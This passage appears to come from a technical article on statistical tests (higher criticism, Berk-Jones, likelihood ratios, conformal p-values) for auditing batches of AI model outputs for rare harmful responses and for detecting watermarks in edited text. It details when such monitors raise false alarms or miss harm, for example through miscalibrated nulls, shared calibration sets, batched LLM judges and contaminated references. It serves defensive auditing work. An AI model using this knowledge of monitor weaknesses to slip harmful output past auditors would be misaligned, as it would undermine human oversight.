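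Moscovich and colleagues compared the power of four tests in batches of 1,000 and 10,000, varying the fraction of signals and the size of their shift. The sum of the scores had the most power when signals were common and faint. HC had the most when signals were very few and strong, and the largest score was nearly as powerful there. Between these extremes, the exact version of BJ had the most power, and the likelihood-ratio version had similar power.

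### Why the smallest p-value dominates HC

HC divides each excess by its standard deviation, which makes different cut-offs comparable only if the counts are roughly normal. Counts of very small p-values are not. If the smallest of 10,000 p-values is 0.000001, the first HC term is

100 × (0.0001 − 0.000001) / √0.000001 = 9.9,

while the first BJ term is

log 100 − 0.99 = 3.6.

Read as a z-score, HC's 9.9 would have a probability below 10^(−22), but one harmless batch in a hundred reaches it. BJ's 3.6 converts to 2.7 on the z-like scale, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.4%. That is also below the true 1%, but by a factor of less than three.

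When the smallest p-value is tiny, the first HC term is close to 1/√(n·p(1)), so HC's threshold rises steeply as the false-alarm rate falls. Li and Siegmund found that it rises from about 10 at a 1% rate to about 31 at 0.1%. At the threshold of 10, the smallest p-value alone triggers an alarm in 0.98% of harmless batches, nearly all of the 1% allowed. HC is then almost the same as Bonferroni, except that it also raises an alarm for an excess of ten standard deviations at any other cut-off. Under BJ, the smallest p-value triggers an alarm in only about 0.06% of harmless batches, so the threshold can be low enough to be useful at the other cut-offs.

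Moscovich and colleagues give an example of what HC can miss. If half the p-values in a batch of 100 are below 0.25, where chance would put a quarter of them, the excess is 5.8 standard deviations, yet HC at a 1% false-alarm rate does not detect it.

The problem gets worse when an auditor tests many groups of responses separately, say by customer or topic, because each test then needs a very small false-alarm rate. Li and Siegmund studied a similar problem in genetics, looking for short altered stretches shared by a few of 674 DNA sequences. They tested several hundred thousand overlapping stretches with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. Even without its three smallest p-values, HC needed a threshold of 20. The trimmed HC needed 9.3, and a close variant of BJ needed 6.0 on the z-like scale. When 9% of the sequences carried a shift of one standard deviation, HC found 21% of the altered stretches,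 the trimmed HC found 35%, and the BJ variant found 42%.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy, the trimmed HC, misses one or two blatant responses because it reaches its 1% threshold of about 4 only when several p-values are small. On average, one p-value falls below a cut-off of 1/n by chance, with a standard deviation of about one, so the statistic reaches 4 only if at least five p-values are around 1/n or smaller. This explains the 4% power in the table for two signals with a shift of 5.

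Skipping a fixed number of the smallest p-values has a similar drawback. If the auditor drops just the smallest, the 1% threshold falls only to between 5 and 6, because the second-smallest also produces large values fairly often. A single harmful response then has almost no effect on the result, however extreme its score.

An auditor can also truncate the range of cut-offs at the other end. Qiu (2025) compared the two kinds of truncation in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* and found that leaving out the larger cut-offs reduces power slightly when signals are moderately sparse, while leaving out the smallest reduces it greatly when they are very sparse. Li, Ruan and colleagues use a truncated test to detect watermarks in text.

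Another approach, equivalent to the exact version of BJ, gives every rank the same false-alarm probability. For a batch of 1,000 and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* puts that probability at 0.122%. HC's false-alarm probability is higher than this at the five smallest p-values and lower at all the others.

Equal levels weaken the test against a single extreme response. In a batch of 1,000, the smallest p-value triggers HC if it is below about 0.00004, but triggers the equal-level test only if it is below about 0.0000012. For normal scores, the response must be 4.7 standard deviations above the harmless mean instead of 3.9. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for an auditor who has no other reason to expect just one harmful response.

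Walther's own proposal avoids taking a maximum. His average likelihood ratio is

ALR = ½ LR(1) + ½ Σ LR(i) / (i log(n/3)), with i running from 2 to n/2.

LR(i) is the binomial likelihood ratio at the i-th smallest p-value. It equals exp(n·K(i/n, p(i))), or 1 if there is no excess of small p-values at that rank. Half the weight goes to the smallest p-value, where the evidence is when signals are very rare. The rest is spread over the other ranks in proportion to 1/i, which gives similar total weight to ranks 10 to 100 and ranks 100 to 1,000.

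In the earlier example of 25 p-values below 0.001 in a batch of 10,000, the likelihood ratio at that cut-off is about 2,700. Its weight is 1/(2 × 25 × 8.1), or about 1/405, so this term alone adds 6.7. A smallest p-value of 0.000001 would add 18 or 19. Walther's approximate 5% threshold is a little above 6, so either term alone would trigger an alarm.

In Walther's simulations, the average likelihood ratio was about as powerful as HC when signals were very sparse and about as powerful as BJ when they were less sparse. It therefore looks like the best general choice of the three for deciding whether to flag a batch. Its main drawback is that, as an average, it does not identify a single cut-off where reviewers should start reading. Li and Siegmund also consider it less suitable for estimating the number of signals or finding them.

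### Setting the threshold

The theoretical growth rate of HC in harmless batches, √(2 log log n), is useless as a threshold in practice. Walther found that HC exceeds it in 46% of harmless batches of a million. BJ exceeds its corresponding threshold, log log n, in 35% of such batches.

The true 5% threshold for HC hardly changes with batch size. *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* reports exact values of 4.725 for 100 p-values and 4.736 for 1,000. The quantity √(2 log log n) does not reach 4.7 until n has nearly 30,000 digits.

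A more refined formula, based on the limiting distribution of the maximum, helps BJ much more than HC. Walther tested it at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate for BJ was between 6% and 7% for most batch sizes from 100 to a million, and an adjustment by Wellner and Koltchinskii brought it to about 6%. For HC, the actual rate was still 18% at a batch size of a million.

The formula fails for HC because its proof relies on the smallest p-values becoming irrelevant as n grows. The proof sets aside roughly the first (log n)^5 terms and treats the rest as normal. For a million responses, (log n)^5 is about 503,000, which is more than the 500,000 terms in HC. The normal approximation for the remaining terms can also become accurate slowly. Moscovich and colleagues calculate that at rank n^(1/4), two standard deviations from the mean, one of the approximation's error terms stays above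 0.1 until n exceeds about 1.7 × 10^15.

Simulation is the easiest alternative. The auditor draws n uniform random numbers, computes the statistic, repeats this many times and takes the 99th percentile as the 1% threshold. With 100,000 repetitions, the estimated false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points if the true rate is 1%. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the same simulation would produce only about one false alarm, which is far too few to estimate the rate accurately.

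Faster methods start by turning the threshold into a limit c(i) for each rank i. A batch passes only if every p(i) stays above its limit, so the false-alarm rate is the probability that at least one p(i) in a harmless batch falls below its limit.

Li and Siegmund approximate this probability by splitting it according to which rank is the last to break its limit. Only one rank can be last, so they add the probabilities for the different ranks. For each rank, they multiply the chance that p(i) is below c(i) by an estimated chance that all later p-values stay above their own limits. For thresholds where the approximation gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, their simulations gave rates between 0.9% and 1.01%.

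Moscovich and colleagues compute the exact probability that all p-values stay above their limits by writing it as a nested integral over the sorted p-values. Each integration raises the degree of a polynomial by one, so a computer only has to track the coefficients. A naive version fails at about 150 p-values because rounding errors accumulate, but theirs works up to about 50,000.

*Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics* (Moscovich, 2020) describes a method that handles hundreds of thousands of p-values and takes 0.15 seconds for 10,000. It moves through the limits in order and tracks the probability of each possible count of p-values so far, excluding paths that have already crossed a limit. To find a threshold, the auditor repeats the calculation with higher or lower values until it gives the desired false-alarm rate. The same program can calculate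 power if the auditor specifies a mixture of harmless and harmful scores, so the auditor can plan an audit without simulation.

These methods all assume independent, continuous p-values. *Package {SetTest}* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) provides software for BJ that accepts a table of correlations between the scores. An auditor would still have to estimate those correlations, which is difficult when the batch contains near-duplicate responses.

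### Simpler tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a poor choice for detecting rare harm. In a batch of 10,000 at a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm requires a gap of about 0.0122 between the observed and expected fractions of p-values below a cut-off, whichever cut-off is used. The 122 smallest p-values therefore can't set off an alarm at their own ranks, even if they are all zero. The test is better at detecting a shift in the whole batch.

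Fisher's method is also more powerful than BJ when signals are common. For 400 faint signals in 5,000, Fisher's power is about 90%, because its total rises by nearly four standard deviations, while BJ's power is 81%. For five strong signals in 1,000, Fisher's power is about 25% and BJ's is 81%. An auditor who suspects a slight, widespread change should use Fisher's method or the average score, and check the null distribution very carefully.

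Bonferroni is a more serious competitor. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, point out that it does worse than HC in the standard theory because that theory assumes every signal has the same strength. If strengths vary, and very strong signals are at least as common as under a normal curve, Bonferroni reaches the same detection boundary as HC for all sparse signals, because the few strongest signals provide enough evidence by themselves. Harmful responses probably vary in this way, from borderline to blatant, though a classifier whose scores are capped may hide the difference.

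A Bonferroni alarm also identifies a specific response that somebody can read. As long as each p-value is valid, Bonferroni's false-alarm rate stays within the limit no matter how the responses are related. Li and Fithian warn that even slight correlations can give HC far too many false alarms. They suggest combining Bonferroni with a chi-squared test, which adds up the squared scores and detects signals that are common but faint. In their simulations, the combination had high power whether signals were rare or common.

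The remaining alternative is to count the p-values below one cut-off chosen in advance and apply a binomial test. In the earlier batch of 10,000, fifteen harmful responses have p-values between 0.0001 and 0.001, and about ten harmless responses also have p-values below 0.001. The table shows how many p-values must fall below 0.001 for each test to flag a batch at a 1% false-alarm rate, and how likely this batch is to contain that many.

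| Test | Count needed below 0.001 | Probability of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial count at 0.001 | 19 | 99% |
| Binomial counts at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, each at a third of 1% | 21 | 93% |
| HC without p-values below 1/n | 23 | 78% |
| BJ | 24 | 67% |
| HC over all p-values | 42 | below 0.01% |

The tests that search all cut-offs could also raise an alarm at a neighbouring cut-off, so their true power is somewhat higher. But the single count is still clearly the best test here, and its false-alarm rate can be calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

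The test's weakness is that the auditor has to choose the right cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, the same fifteen responses would trigger an alarm only about 17% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.0001, the test would do no better than chance, because none of the fifteen falls below it. Counting at three cut-offs and dividing the false-alarm rate among them avoids most of this risk and lowers power by only six percentage points in the example.

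Li and Siegmund's genetic simulations also suggest that a rough guess at the fraction of affected sequences can be enough. They compared their variant of BJ with a method by Siegmund, Yakir and Zhang that requires such a guess. They ran that method with two guesses, 0.5% and 20%, giving each half the false-alarm rate. It had 10 to 24 percentage points more power than the BJ variant in all seven settings, where the true fractions ranged from 0.5% to 50%.

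A fixed cut-off is therefore better when the auditor has labelled examples of the harm and knows how the classifier scores them. It also suits a judge with only a few possible scores, since the auditor can test every cut-off and divide the false-alarm rate among them. BJ or the average likelihood ratio is safer when scores are fine-grained and the harm may be new, because the auditor can then learn little from past examples about where its p-values will fall.

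## When the scores of harmless responses have a known distribution

HC and BJ measure how far a batch departs from the null distribution F0, so an error in F0 can trigger an alarm even when no response is harmful. Suppose an auditor believes that 0.1% of harmless responses score above some cut-off, but the true figure is 0.11%. In a batch of a million harmless responses, about 1,100 will have p-values below 0.001, while the auditor expects 1,000. The standard deviation of this count is about 32, so the excess of 100 is about three standard deviations.

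If scores follow a normal curve, the auditor makes this mistake by setting the average harmless score 0.03 standard deviations too low, or by underestimating the standard deviation by 1%. The error in the average produces an even larger excess at larger cut-offs, more than 16 standard deviations at a cut-off of 0.1. Because both tests check every cut-off, they tend to pick the one where F0 fits worst.

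In a batch of n responses, a relative error d in a tail probability t adds about d√(nt) standard deviations to the excess at that cut-off. To keep this below one standard deviation, an auditor with a million responses must know a tail probability of 0.1 to within 0.3%, one of 0.001 to within 3%, and one of 0.00001 to within 30%. For a batch of 10,000, the requirements are ten times looser. They are strictest at the large cut-offs, where rare harm has little effect on the excess. Leaving out cut-offs above, say, 0.01 removes much of the risk from these errors, and Qiu's results on truncation suggest that it sacrifices little power.

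### Randomness that the auditor controls

The most reliable null distribution comes from randomness introduced on purpose. In watermarking, for example, whoever holds the secret random key can calculate how unmarked text will score. Harmfulness scores don't depend on such a key, but an auditor can send the same prompts to the audited model and a reference model, such as its previous version, and compare the scores in pairs. If the two models behave alike, a difference of any given size is equally likely to be in either direction.

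Unlike raw harm scores, differences of this kind are symmetric about zero, which is the one condition that the tests in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* need. The main test sorts the pairs by the size of the difference, largest first, and gives each pair a sign of +1 if the audited model scored higher and −1 if it scored lower. With S_k as the sum of the first k signs, the statistic is

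M = max over k of S_k / √k.

Like HC, M is the largest standardised excess over all cut-offs. If every response is harmless, the signs of the differences behave like fair coin tosses, so the auditor can simulate M's threshold without knowing how the classifier scores harmless text. A simpler test ranks the differences by absolute size and counts how many, starting from the largest, are positive before the first negative one. The chance that the first seven are all positive is 1 in 128, so raising an alarm at seven or more keeps the false-alarm rate below 1%. In the paper's simulations, the simpler test clearly did better when departures were very rare.

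Paired comparisons also work when some prompts attract much higher scores than others, because each comparison stays within one prompt. However, the reference score adds noise. Donoho and Kipnis (2022), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, studied HC when every category has its own unknown baseline, which can be estimated only from a second sample. For normal scores, and for tables with large counts, the required r is exactly twice its value for a known baseline, so the required shift is √2 times as large. For 100 harmful responses in a million, the required shift rises from 2.1 to 3.0.

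The loss is more serious for tables of small counts, such as the number of flagged responses on each of many narrow topics. When the baseline is known, HC detects increases of every size in the range that Donoho and Kipnis considered, but it misses the smaller ones when a second sample takes the baseline's place.

Using several reference responses per prompt reduces the noise. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor takes one response from the model under test and several from the reference model for each prompt, then records where the tested model's response ranks among the reference responses. If the models are the same, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the sorted ranks and an even spread. The test gives no extra weight to the tail,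 so an auditor looking for rare harm would do better to apply HC or BJ to the same ranks.

The ordinary thresholds for HC and BJ remain valid here because no two prompts share reference responses. But with 100 references per prompt, a batch of 10,000 requires a million extra responses, and even then, a harmful response that outscores all 100 of its references is known only to have a p-value below about 0.01. About 99 harmless responses can be expected to outscore all their references too, with a standard deviation of about ten, so the auditor needs around 40 harmful ones for an excess of four standard deviations.

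### Calibration sets and conformal p-values

A cheaper approach uses a single calibration set for the whole batch. The auditor collects m responses that are known or assumed to be harmless, scores them with the same classifier, and gives each response in the batch a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (m + 1).

If a response is harmless and comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking. The p-value is therefore valid no matter how bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier reduces the test's power. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) identifies exchangeability as the property behind this argument, meaning that reordering the responses does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one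 distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws.

With m calibration responses, no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(m + 1). Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that a small calibration set can therefore weaken any test that uses these p-values. The effect is greatest for Bonferroni. In a batch of 10,000 at a 1% false-alarm rate, it needs a p-value of one in a million or lower, which requires at least 999,999 calibration responses. With fewer, it can never raise an alarm. HC and BJ can still respond to an unusual number of p-values at the minimum.

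The other difficulty is that all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every response in the batch looks more suspicious than it should. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that the p-values of any two harmless responses have a correlation of exactly 1/(m + 2), and that the same holds after any transformation of them. With m = 1,000 calibration responses, this correlation is below 0.1%, but it adds up over the about 50 million pairs in a batch of 10,000 responses.

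The effect is easiest to calculate at one cut-off t, which we can take to be a multiple of 1/(m + 1). The calibration set turns t into a threshold on the score. Let T be the true share of harmless responses above that threshold. It varies from one calibration set to another, with mean t and variance t(1 − t)/(m + 2). Given T, the number of harmless responses in the batch above the threshold is binomial, with mean nT and variance nT(1 − T). Adding the variance within calibration sets to the variance between them gives

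n·t(1 − t) · [1 + (n − 1)/(m + 2)].

The first part is the ordinary binomial variance, so the standard deviation of the count is about √(1 + n/m) times the binomial one. This factor is the same at every such cut-off.

A test that ignores this factor raises too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues proved this for Fisher's method and for a broad class of other sums over the batch, including a simple count at one cut-off. For large samples, the true false-alarm rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z/√(1 + n/m), where z is the threshold the auditor believes is correct. The table applies their formula.

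| Calibration set | Noise factor | True rate of a nominal 5% test | True rate of a nominal 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the batch | 3.3 | 31% | 24% |
| a third of the batch | 2.0 | 21% | 12% |
| equal to the batch | 1.4 | 12% | 5% |
| ten times the batch | 1.05 | 5.8% | 1.3% |

These false alarm rates are averages over calibration sets, and an auditor usually has only one set. When the set is a tenth the size of the batch, a nominal 5% test has a false alarm rate of 5% or less for half of calibration sets. But for about 30% of sets, more than half of harmless batches set off an alarm. An auditor who had one of these sets and tested a harmless batch every day would see alarms most days, and might well conclude that the model had a persistent fault.

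The normal approximation is poor in the extreme tail, but the probability is easy to calculate directly. With 1,000 calibration responses and a harmless batch of 10,000, about ten responses in the batch should score higher than every calibration response. An auditor who assumed independence would raise an alarm at 19. However, the count reaches 19 exactly when the 19 highest scores among all 11,000 responses come from the batch, which has a probability of about (10/11)^19, or 16%. The threshold would have to be 49 for the probability of a false alarm to fall below 1%.

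### Repairs for a shared calibration set

The best way to correct HC and BJ is to simulate their thresholds with the dependence among p-values included. When harmless responses are exchangeable and no scores tie, the joint distribution of their conformal p-values depends only on m and n. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) uses this fact to bound the share of mistakes among selected items, but it applies equally well to a global test. The simulation works as it does for a known F0, except that the auditor draws m + n uniform random numbers each time, treats the first m as calibration scores and computes conformal p-values for the rest. A theorem in the same paper shows that, if the auditor picks the percentile slightly conservatively, 999 repetitions are enough to put the false-alarm rate of a 1% test between 0.9% and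 1%, averaged over the simulations.

In their comparison, Song and colleagues found that BJ gave loose bounds except at small cut-offs. This is weak evidence about the BJ test as Berk and Jones defined it, because Song and colleagues' formula swaps the two arguments of K. The swap gives a different member of Jager and Wellner's family, which a single tiny p-value barely affects.

Fisher's method has a simple correction. Its statistic has a mean of about 2n in a harmless batch, and Bates and colleagues show that dividing the distance from this mean by √(1 + n/m) restores the intended false-alarm rate in large samples. Dividing the whole statistic by that factor would push the false-alarm rate far below the intended level. The corrected test is still a poor choice for detecting rare harm, although *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) found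 it the most powerful of several global tests in every comparison on simulated spatial patterns.

A more general repair, from Bates and colleagues, raises the p-values so that they are valid for the particular calibration set in hand, except for a chosen fraction of unlucky sets. Given the set, these p-values are independent, so any standard test can use them. However, the guarantee reduces power in the tail. With 1,000 calibration responses and a 10% allowance for unlucky sets, one version of the method raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. In a batch of 10,000, uniform p-values would put 46 at or below 0.0046 by chance, but only about ten harmless responses have p-values that low. The first 36 or so harmful responses therefore only bring the count up to the 46 expected by chance.

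No correction recovers the power lost by estimating F0 from calibration responses. In a batch of a million with a known F0, an excess of four standard deviations at a cut-off of 0.001 requires about 126 harmful responses beyond the cut-off. It requires about 180 when F0 is estimated from a million calibration responses, and about 420 with 100,000. If the calibration set stays fixed while the batch grows, the lowest detectable rate of harm eventually stops falling. With 10,000 calibration responses, the auditor knows a tail probability of 0.001 only to within about 0.0003, and so cannot detect a rate of harm much below 0.1% at this cut-off, however many responses are scored. Larger batches can therefore make up for a mediocre classifier, as the theory predicts, only if the calibration set grows with them.

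Corrected thresholds also leave false alarms unevenly spread across calibration sets. When the calibration set is a tenth the size of the batch and a corrected 5% test is run at one cut-off, about 4% of calibration sets produce alarms on more than half of harmless batches, while most of the others almost never produce a false alarm. So after an alarm, it makes sense to repeat the test with a fresh calibration set before looking for a fault in the model.

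Some methods try to make better use of a small calibration set. The software that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe can replace the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the calibration scores. This allows arbitrarily small p-values but loses the guarantee that ranks provide, because the curve's shape beyond the highest calibration score is a guess. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) presents a method that avoids dividing the reference data between training a classifier and calibrating it, and applies it to malicious prompts. The method is designed to pick out individual items, and its main advantage disappears if the auditor already has a trained classifier, since every harmless response can then go into the calibration set.

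### Estimating the null from the batch itself

An auditor with no reference data can try to estimate F0 from the batch. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed an "empirical null", a normal curve fitted to the middle of the scores, where nearly all responses should be harmless, and extended into the tails. If harmful responses are rare, they hardly affect the fit. But the method assumes that the middle of the distribution determines the tail, which isn't guaranteed for a harm classifier's scores.

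Even a small departure from a normal curve can produce many more small p-values than expected. Suppose harmless scores follow Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is hard to tell from a normal curve by eye. If the auditor fits a normal curve to the middle half of the scores, the cut-off that should have a tail probability of 0.001 has a tail probability of about 0.0019. A million harmless responses would then produce about 900 more p-values below 0.001 than expected, an excess of nearly 30 standard deviations.

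When the responses come in groups, a permutation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the score distribution. *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* (Stoepker, Castro and colleagues, 2020) considers many streams of measurements, a few of which may run higher than the rest. For an auditor, each stream might be one customer's responses. The test counts how many stream averages exceed each of a grid of thresholds and compares these counts with those obtained after shuffling all the measurements among the streams. The largest standardised excess is a version of HC. Repeated shuffling also determines how large this excess must be to raise an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size if the measurements are independent.

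Permutation loses very little power. In simulations with 1,000 streams of 48 measurements each, where 12 or 3 of the streams were abnormal, the test did almost as well as one that used the true null distribution. It also performed well with much shorter streams. With one measurement per stream it has no power, because shuffling leaves the same set of values. An auditor could therefore use permutation to detect that a few customers receive many harmful responses, but not to detect harm spread thinly over all customers.

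### Responses that depend on one another

Shuffling treats two responses to the same customer as no more alike than two responses to different customers. Stoepker and colleagues show how much this can matter using daily Covid-19 diagnoses in 355 Dutch municipalities. After setting aside the obvious outliers, they tested 146 overlapping five-day windows at the 5% level. The test raised an alarm in 113 windows on the raw figures, but in only 43 when they first removed the part of each day's figure that could be predicted from the previous day's. The dependence was mild, with a median estimated correlation of 0.22 from one day to the next, yet the way they modelled it greatly changed the number of alarms. The drop is not a count of false alarms, because some of the 113 may have reflected real local outbreaks.

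Repeated prompts cause a similar problem in an audit. Suppose a batch has ten responses to each prompt, and whether one response passes the cut-off has a correlation of 0.2 with whether another response to the same prompt passes. The variance of the number that pass is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times the binomial value, and a nominal 1% test at one cut-off flags about 8% of harmless batches. The auditor can keep one response per prompt, which removes the problem but discards data, or combine each prompt's ten scores into one and rank it among combined scores from calibration prompts that also have ten responses each.

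A judge can create dependence between the scores of unrelated responses. To save money, developers often ask a language model to grade many items in one prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave five small open-weight models 2,000 items per task in groups of 25, then regrouped them at random. When the models judged harm in social media comments and graded short exam answers, regrouping changed 11 to 22% of their decisions. For four larger models, it changed 6 to 15%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not notice the effect.

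Grouping also shifts the verdicts systematically. In 8 to 18% of cases, a majority vote over fifteen random groupings still disagreed with the verdict on the same item when it was graded alone. An auditor who calibrates a judge on single responses and then grades the batch in groups is therefore comparing scores on two different scales. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time. If that is too expensive, the auditor can mix the calibration responses and the batch at random within the same prompts. When the responses are exchangeable, random mixing keeps their scores exchangeable, however strongly the other items in a prompt influence a verdict, and the simulated thresholds for conformal p-values remain correct.

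Correlation can help detection if the auditor knows its structure. Peter Hall and Jiashun Jin studied HC with correlated normal noise and showed that a modified version that uses the correlations detects fainter signals than any test can when the noise is independent. Stoepker and colleagues note that this work assumes the distributions are known. An auditor of free-form text would have to estimate the correlations as well as F0, and the correlations would probably be harder to estimate.

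### Differences between prompts

Harmless answers to some questions score much higher than harmless answers to others, so even independent responses do not share one null distribution. Suppose 5% of prompts concern chemistry, and harmless answers to these pass a cut-off 1% of the time, while other harmless answers pass it about 0.05% of the time. The overall rate is about 0.1%. If chemistry prompts rise to 6% of the total, it becomes about 0.11%, the same error as in the opening example. A slightly different mix of users can therefore produce an excess of three standard deviations in a batch of a million, and the mix in real traffic changes from week to week.

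Reference responses to the same prompts remove this problem completely, which is the best reason to obtain them. With a calibration set, the auditor can correct part of the problem by comparing chemistry answers only with chemistry answers, but this leaves a smaller calibration set for each topic. Alternatively, the auditor can weight the calibration responses so that their mix matches that of the batch. In the example, each chemistry response would get a weight of 6/5 and each of the others 94/95.

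*Almost Controlled* (2026) sets out strict conditions for weighting in a related problem. The batch may differ from the calibration set in how often each kind of prompt occurs, but harmless answers to a given kind of prompt must have the same score distribution in both. The ratio of the two frequencies must also stay within a fixed bound. Weights cannot correct for kinds of prompt that the calibration set does not cover. Lee and colleagues also provide a weighted version of their method, which likewise requires a known shift. In practice the auditor would have to estimate the weights, and an error of a few per cent in them again matters in a large batch.

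A tester can also treat a range of prompt mixes as ordinary, which makes the null composite. The test then raises an alarm only if no mix in the range explains the high scores. This protects against false alarms when traffic changes, but the test will miss harmful responses if their effect on the scores resembles that of a rise in chemistry questions.

### References that contain harm

Nearly all these methods compare the batch with other responses, and somebody has to vouch for those. If they come from a reference model that sometimes fails, harmful responses become part of the null distribution. Let ε0 be the rate of harm in the reference and ε1 the rate in the batch, and suppose harmful responses score alike in both. The batch then looks like reference responses mixed with an extra fraction

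(ε1 − ε0) / (1 − ε0)

of harmful ones, and only this extra fraction can produce a genuine alarm. If both models fail once in a thousand responses, a batch of a million contains about 1,000 harmful responses, and a perfectly calibrated test flags it no more often than a harmless batch.

The test detects a rise in scores above the reference. This suits a developer deciding whether a new version is worse than the one already in use, but not an auditor who wants to know whether the model ever helps someone build a weapon. An alarm also doesn't prove that a new model is worse, because its scores can rise for harmless reasons. For example, it may discuss violent history in more detail or quote a user's threat before declining to help.

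Harmful responses in the calibration set also make those in the batch harder to detect, because they raise the batch responses' p-values. Suppose 100 of 100,000 calibration responses are harmful and score above all the harmless ones. A typical harmful response in the batch then has about 50 calibration scores above it, so its p-value is about 0.0005, instead of the 0.00001 it would have with a clean calibration set. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) confirms in experiments that contamination generally makes conformal tests too cautious, reducing power without adding false alarms.

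Cleaning the set carelessly can reverse this. Deleting every calibration response with a suspiciously high score also removes some harmless responses, which makes the tail of the null distribution too thin. If the auditor deletes the 50 highest scores from a clean set of 100,000, about 1,000 responses in a harmless batch of a million will have p-values below 0.0005, where the auditor expects 500. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* studies a better method, in which people label a limited number of the most suspicious items, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. If the labels are right, high-scoring harmless responses stay in the set.

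This still misses harmful calibration responses that the classifier scored as ordinary. Someone has to read a random sample to put an upper bound on how many there are. If a reader finds nothing harmful in 3,000 randomly chosen calibration responses and makes no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A batch of a million responses with the same rate would contain 1,000 harmful ones and give the auditor no reason for concern.

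## Experiments on watermarked and edited text

Watermark detection needs no calibration set, because a secret key fixes the null distribution exactly. Researchers have therefore tested HC and BJ on real model output without the errors in F0 that affect an audit for harm. The batch here is a single text, and its items are tokens (words or parts of words). After someone edits a watermarked text, only some tokens still carry the mark, and the detector has to detect their presence among the rest.

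### How the Gumbel-max watermark produces p-values

To write each token, a language model gives every token w in its vocabulary a probability P_w and draws one at random. A watermark replaces the random draw with a calculation that the key holder can repeat. In the Gumbel-max watermark, which Scott Aaronson proposed and OpenAI implemented internally, the software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a cryptographic hash function. This supplies a number U_w between 0 and 1 for every token, and the model picks the token with the largest value of

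log(U_w) / P_w.

The logarithm is negative, so an unlikely token is chosen only if its U_w is very close to 1. Each token is still chosen with probability P_w, so a reader without the key sees nothing unusual.

The detector recomputes these numbers and looks up Y, the number for the token that appears in the text. Somebody who writes without the key cannot favour tokens with high numbers, so Y is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the topic or style, and so is the p-value 1 − Y.

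Y tends to be higher in watermarked text. If the model picked a token of probability P, the chance that Y falls below y is y^(1/P). The median p-value is then 0.007 for a token with a probability of 0.01, 0.29 for one with a probability of 0.5, and 0.497 for one with a probability of 0.99, so nearly all the evidence comes from low-probability tokens. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) justifies reducing each token to Y because Y increases with a close approximation to the likelihood ratio for a watermark, computed under whichever token probabilities favour the watermark most.

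In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the watermark's hash used the previous five tokens, so changing one token erases the mark on that token and on up to five after it. For these tokens, the detector computes numbers that had no influence on the choice of token, so their p-values become uniform. An edited text is therefore a sparse mixture in which ε is the fraction of tokens that keep their mark. Marked tokens correspond to harmful responses and unmarked tokens to harmless ones.

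### The truncated test and its boundary

Li and colleagues compare the observed fraction F(r) of p-values below each cut-off r with the expected fraction r, using the divergence K_s that links HC and BJ:

S = max over r of K_s(F(r), r), where F(r) exceeds r.

The version with s = 2 is equivalent to HC, and the version with s = 1 is equivalent to BJ. The experiments also included s = 1.5. Because HC has a heavy tail, the truncated test skips the smallest cut-offs, usually those below 1/n. The thresholds come from simulation.

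Their theory has two exponents, p and q (p is not a p-value here). The fraction of tokens that keep their mark is ε = n^(−p), so p is the rarity exponent earlier called β. The other exponent measures how predictable the text is. If Δ is the probability that the model picks anything other than its favourite token, then Δ = n^(−q), and a higher q means a weaker mark. For p up to 1/2, detection is possible in the limit when

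q + 2p < 1

and impossible when q + 2p exceeds 1. The truncated test reaches this boundary without knowing p or q, for every s between −1 and 2. Detectors that add up a fixed score over all tokens succeed only when q + p < 1/2.

The difference arises because the evidence is concentrated in a few small p-values. When the model generates its most likely token, the p-value is almost uniform. With probability Δ it generates another token, and the p-value is then usually around Δ or smaller. Marked tokens therefore add roughly nεΔ p-values in this range, where the chance count has a standard deviation of only about √(nΔ), so the excess is about ε√(nΔ) standard deviations. A sum over the whole text includes the noise from all n tokens, which reduces the excess to about εΔ√n standard deviations. In the normal model, the average score does as well as HC once there are more than √n departures. It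 does worse here because most marked tokens have nearly uniform p-values and only a few have small ones.

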